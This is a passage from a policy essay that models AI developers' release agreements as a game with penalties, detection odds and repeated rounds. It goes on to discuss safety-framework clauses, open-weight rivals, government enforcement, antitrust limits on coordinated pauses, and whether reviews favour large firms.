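If developer B holds back, developer A gets 8 by doing the same and 10 by releasing early. If B releases early, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by releasing early too. A therefore gains 2 by breaking the agreement whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release early and get 5, although each would have got 8 if both had kept the agreement.

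A penalty can reverse this. If F is the penalty and p is the chance that a company which breaks the agreement has to pay it, breaking the agreement stops being worthwhile when

p × F > 2.

If the chance of detection is 40% and every detected breach is penalised, the penalty F must be greater than 2 / 0.4 = 5. With a penalty of 6, for example, the expected loss is 2.4, so a company that released early against a patient rival would expect 7.6, less than the 8 it could have had by waiting.

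If each point were worth $100 million, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million. California's $1 million fines would make almost no difference, while Europe's maximum would be just enough to deter a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. The White House accord of September 2026 has no legal penalties.

Better detection can substitute for a larger fine. If the chance of detection rose from 40% to 80%, a penalty above 2.5 would be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that each frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic has committed to this and begun working with such evaluators. They could notice a skipped test or a rushed launch weeks before someone without that access would, but after years of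 working alongside a company's staff, they may also come to adopt the staff's views.

### What the game leaves out

The game has only one round, but real developers release models every few months and can respond to what a rival did last time. Suppose that after one breach both companies release early for ever. A company that keeps the agreement gets 8 in every round, while one that breaks it gets 10 once and 5 from then on. If d is the value a company places on the next round compared with this one, keeping the agreement is better when

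8 / (1 − d) > 10 + 5d / (1 − d),

which is true whenever d is above 0.4. Two companies that care enough about future releases can therefore keep an agreement without any fine. A company that expects its next model to automate AI research and put it permanently ahead would care much less about later rounds, so the agreement is weakest when the model is most powerful.

In March 2026, White House official Ryan Baasch counted at least five frontier labs in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). If each of five companies independently kept an agreement 90% of the time, all five would keep it only 59% of the time.

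The payoffs don't include harm to everyone else. If an early release helped criminals attack hospitals, patients would suffer most of the harm. A penalty just large enough to deter a breach might be much smaller than the damage the breach could do.

A company can also gain from being careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it. Amodei has an obvious interest in presenting his company this way, but the effect is plausible. If a good reputation added more than 2 points to the payoff for holding back, a company would no longer be tempted to release early.

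OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American developers, both slowed down in 2026 without a law requiring it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research after the break-in at Hugging Face, and estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights and improve alignment (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

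Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the rate METR has measured, the length of tasks the best models can complete grows by about 30% in six weeks.

These delays are good evidence that developers care about more than the next launch. But each company chose the length of its own delay and could have ended it at any time. A company would find it harder to wait for someone else's verdict while a rival was announcing a launch date.

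### Clauses tied to a rival's release

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written into their safety frameworks what they may do if a competitor is less careful. OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards more protective than its rival's.

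The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called its framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, but in August it promised to revise the framework.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current on 2 December, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". Its reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

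An appendix lists what Anthropic promises in three situations. "Highly capable" here means that a model could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
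| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for its safety | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a competitor that releases a highly capable model with weak safeguards, which is the case an agreement most needs to cover. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but doesn't promise to. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the policy has no check a model must pass before release. None of the policy's four capability thresholds covers hacking, so the promise to delay while in the lead would not have applied to Claude Mythos Preview unless that model could also automate research.

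The policy does make such a decision harder to hide. If Anthropic thinks industry-wide risk is high and proceeds largely because its own models add little to that risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must then approve the risk report, which the chief executive and one other officer can normally approve themselves.

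Clauses of this kind change the release condition, not the capability threshold, and the release condition is what costs the developer money. Whether they undo an agreement depends on whose behaviour triggers them.

The clause can help preserve the agreement if the trigger is a breach by another signatory. If B knows that A will respond at once to an early release, B can expect 5 from breaking the agreement instead of 10, so it does better to hold back and get 8. But a company that never signed has no agreement to lose. If its release also triggers the clause, the least careful developer outside the agreement can loosen the standard for every signatory.

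Developers can also weaken the standard together while each adds only a little risk. Suppose that five companies release models one after another and each correctly finds that its own release raises the total risk by 4%. The total rises by

1.04⁵ − 1 ≈ 22%.

Stelling and colleagues warned that developers could drift together toward weaker safeguards. OpenAI has promised to remain more protective than its rival, which limits the drift if the rival has decent safeguards but hardly limits it if the rival has none.

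The developers are right that strict refusals by OpenAI mostly inconvenience honest users if criminals can get exactly the same help from another model. But this only holds if the other model is as capable. If it breaks into 30% of test networks and OpenAI's breaks into 60%, relaxing OpenAI's safeguards gives attackers help they couldn't get from the other model.

California, New York and the European Union based their rules partly on companies' own safety frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but if a clause in the framework allows the developer to relax its safeguards, doing so probably doesn't break it.

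Signatories could keep a narrower version of the clause. An outside body would first have to confirm that a rival's model was equally capable and had weaker safeguards. The developer could then relax its own safeguards for 90 days at a time, but only those that no longer prevented anything, and never below an agreed minimum.

### Models from outside the agreement

Open-weight developers are the most important developers outside an agreement, because nobody can recall their models once released. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On the general capability index it used, the gap was similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

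The gap between open-weight and frontier models may be wider in hacking. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes an October estimate of six to seven months. The two organisations used different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has grown since July.

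Developers may release an open-weight model without working safeguards. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in an evaluation by SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Outsiders also make breaking the agreement more tempting. Suppose an outside developer takes customers worth 3 points from any company that is waiting, but none from a company that has already released its model. Holding back then earns 5 points if the other signatory also holds back and 0 if it doesn't, while releasing early still earns 10 and 5 in those two cases. The gain from breaking the agreement rises from 2 points to 5. With a 40% chance of detection, the penalty must therefore exceed 12.5 points, instead of 5, to deter early release.

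Several months can be enough for useful repairs, so Uren (2026) went too far in arguing in June that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over limiting Mythos moot. If it takes 59 days to patch a serious flaw and let users install the update, as estimated earlier, a gap of six and a half months leaves time for about three rounds of repairs, and a gap of four months leaves time for two.

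Delaying a model's release helps only if defenders use the model in the meantime. If a Chinese developer releases a similar model on its own schedule, an American company that withholds its model from everyone for a month gives defenders one month less to work with it before criminals can download the Chinese one. Withholding a model might slow competitors that train on its answers, but this effect is too uncertain to rely on.

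Even with a gap of six and a half months, open-source maintainers working at the pace they kept between May and November would fix only about one in seven of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog.

Publishing a fix can also create a new danger, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Software makers therefore need to use some of the delay to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it on users' machines.

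A few months would achieve less against biological weapons. Governments can use the time to tighten checks on orders of synthetic DNA, but they can't develop and distribute vaccines against unknown threats that quickly.

### What governments gain and lose

An agreement also depends on officials being willing to punish a company that breaks it. They may lack the staff to notice a breach, since CAISI and the EU AI Office both have small teams for this work. If officials act on only half of the breaches they detect, a 40% chance of detection becomes a 20% chance of punishment, and the penalty in the original game has to exceed 10 to deter a breach.

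Small teams also depend on developers for access to models, technical explanations and sometimes computing power. A testing body that can see unreleased models only by invitation has a reason to avoid embarrassing the developer. Anthropic's policy addresses the same problem in private reviewers by excluding anyone with a financial interest in Anthropic and warning against choosing a team whose success depends entirely on companies like it. Governments could apply similar rules to officials who test models, and could give testers a legal right of access so that they would not lose access to the next model after a harsh report.

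Political favouritism can do more damage than a general lack of enforcement. Suppose the fine is 6, and a company that officials dislike has a 40% chance of paying it, while a company close to the White House has a 10% chance. The expected penalty is 2.4 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The first company keeps the agreement and gets 3, while its well-connected rival breaks it and expects 9.4. Published criteria and the right to challenge decisions in court make favouritism harder and reassure companies that suspect it.

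Government officials may also have reasons to break an agreement. Once a developer has handed over its model, officials can ask for more time or for terms that the agreement didn't include. Under Executive Order 14409, the developer could not enforce the agreed limits in court.

Fear of losing to China makes governments reluctant to delay releases. If Chinese models are four months behind, a 30-day review of every American release could cut the American lead in publicly released models by a quarter. But researchers can keep working during a review, and American agencies and trusted partners already have the model. Competition with China is therefore a much stronger argument against pausing development than against a short delay before release.

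Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He still wants companies to slow down while the United States keeps its controls on chip exports and seeks Chinese cooperation on safety. The White House had already agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. A hotline could help both governments respond to an incident, but neither could use it to check whether the other's companies were keeping to a release standard.

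### When rivals agree on timing

Developers could try to solve the problem themselves by promising one another not to release models before a certain date. In the United States, this could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. According to Lawfare, courts treat the most blatant agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up markets, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

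An agreed pause is a hard case because it has a serious purpose but restricts what companies sell and when. A court could see it as "a detailed agreement among direct competitors" about when to bring products to market, in the words of another essay in Lawfare. The features that would make a pause work, such as a common trigger and checks that everyone has stopped, would also make it look like a cartel. Rivals would find it especially hard to agree to fine one another for launching early.

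Developers already face this risk. In September 2026 an antitrust lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The complaint doesn't prove the companies did this, but it will make their lawyers more cautious.

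AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed another way to organise safety talks. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether such cooperation needed special protection, or whether courts could already recognise a genuine and narrow safety agreement.

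Legal doubt also discourages far less controversial cooperation. According to Just Security, in-house lawyers can't confidently let researchers contact counterparts at other companies about security problems, and small firms have less money for legal advice. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wants the competition agencies to create clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The agencies had asked in February for comments on new guidance about collaboration between competitors.

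A safe harbour for sharing jailbreaks, test methods and incident reports would be easy to justify, since none of these requires companies to discuss launch dates or prices. Release dates would be safer to handle through a standard that a government sets by law, or at least agrees with each developer separately. Every developer could then launch as soon as its own model passed. Informal encouragement from officials would not be enough to protect developers, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known about it and gone along with it.

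### Whether review protects large firms

Reviews run by governments also raise the suspicion of "moat-digging". In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026), the legal scholar Daniel Lyons argues that large companies can absorb compliance costs much more easily than startups can. He notes that Sam Altman asked the Senate for federal AI licensing in 2023. Lyons doesn't doubt Altman's sincerity, but recalls an economist's remark that firms have often sought regulation because they find competition inconvenient. He also expects licensing to make products more alike, since every developer would have to meet the same requirements.

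The concern about cost is reasonable. If preparing for a review costs $10 million, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that makes $20 billion a year but 20% for one that makes $50 million. A long queue for reviews would also hurt a startup with one product more than a company with ten.

Governments can reduce this burden by exempting models well below the frontier, paying for the official tests and publishing a practice version. Anthropic's policy likewise recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. But exempting companies by size would be a mistake if a small company had built a model that could break into hardened networks. A capability threshold would exempt most startups but still cover those with dangerous models.

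Lyons's second objection is that nobody can certify a model as safe when even its developer can't predict everything it will do, so a certificate could give people false confidence. This is a good argument against promising that a model is safe, but testers can still establish that it fails a particular test. The British and American institutes certified nothing, but they found faults that developers then repaired.

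He would rely instead on companies' own testing and on lawsuits after harm occurs, which could gradually produce industry standards. His main example is Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview without a government order. That was a responsible choice, but the next developer to reach the same level might choose differently. Lawsuits also come too late to stop an irreversible attack, and a company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues for regulation in addition to liability, and says that following the rules should not protect a company that failed to take reasonable care.

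Delay harms the public even when a review finds nothing wrong. Patients, researchers and security teams wait longer for a better tool, and Lyons blames European regulation for late product launches and lost investment. A review limited to models above a published threshold, with a deadline and early access for defenders, would avoid much of this harm. Officials should still take the harm into account, because only people who can see a launch date notice a delay. An agency that hears mainly about disasters, which everyone notices, will tend to hold models back for too long.
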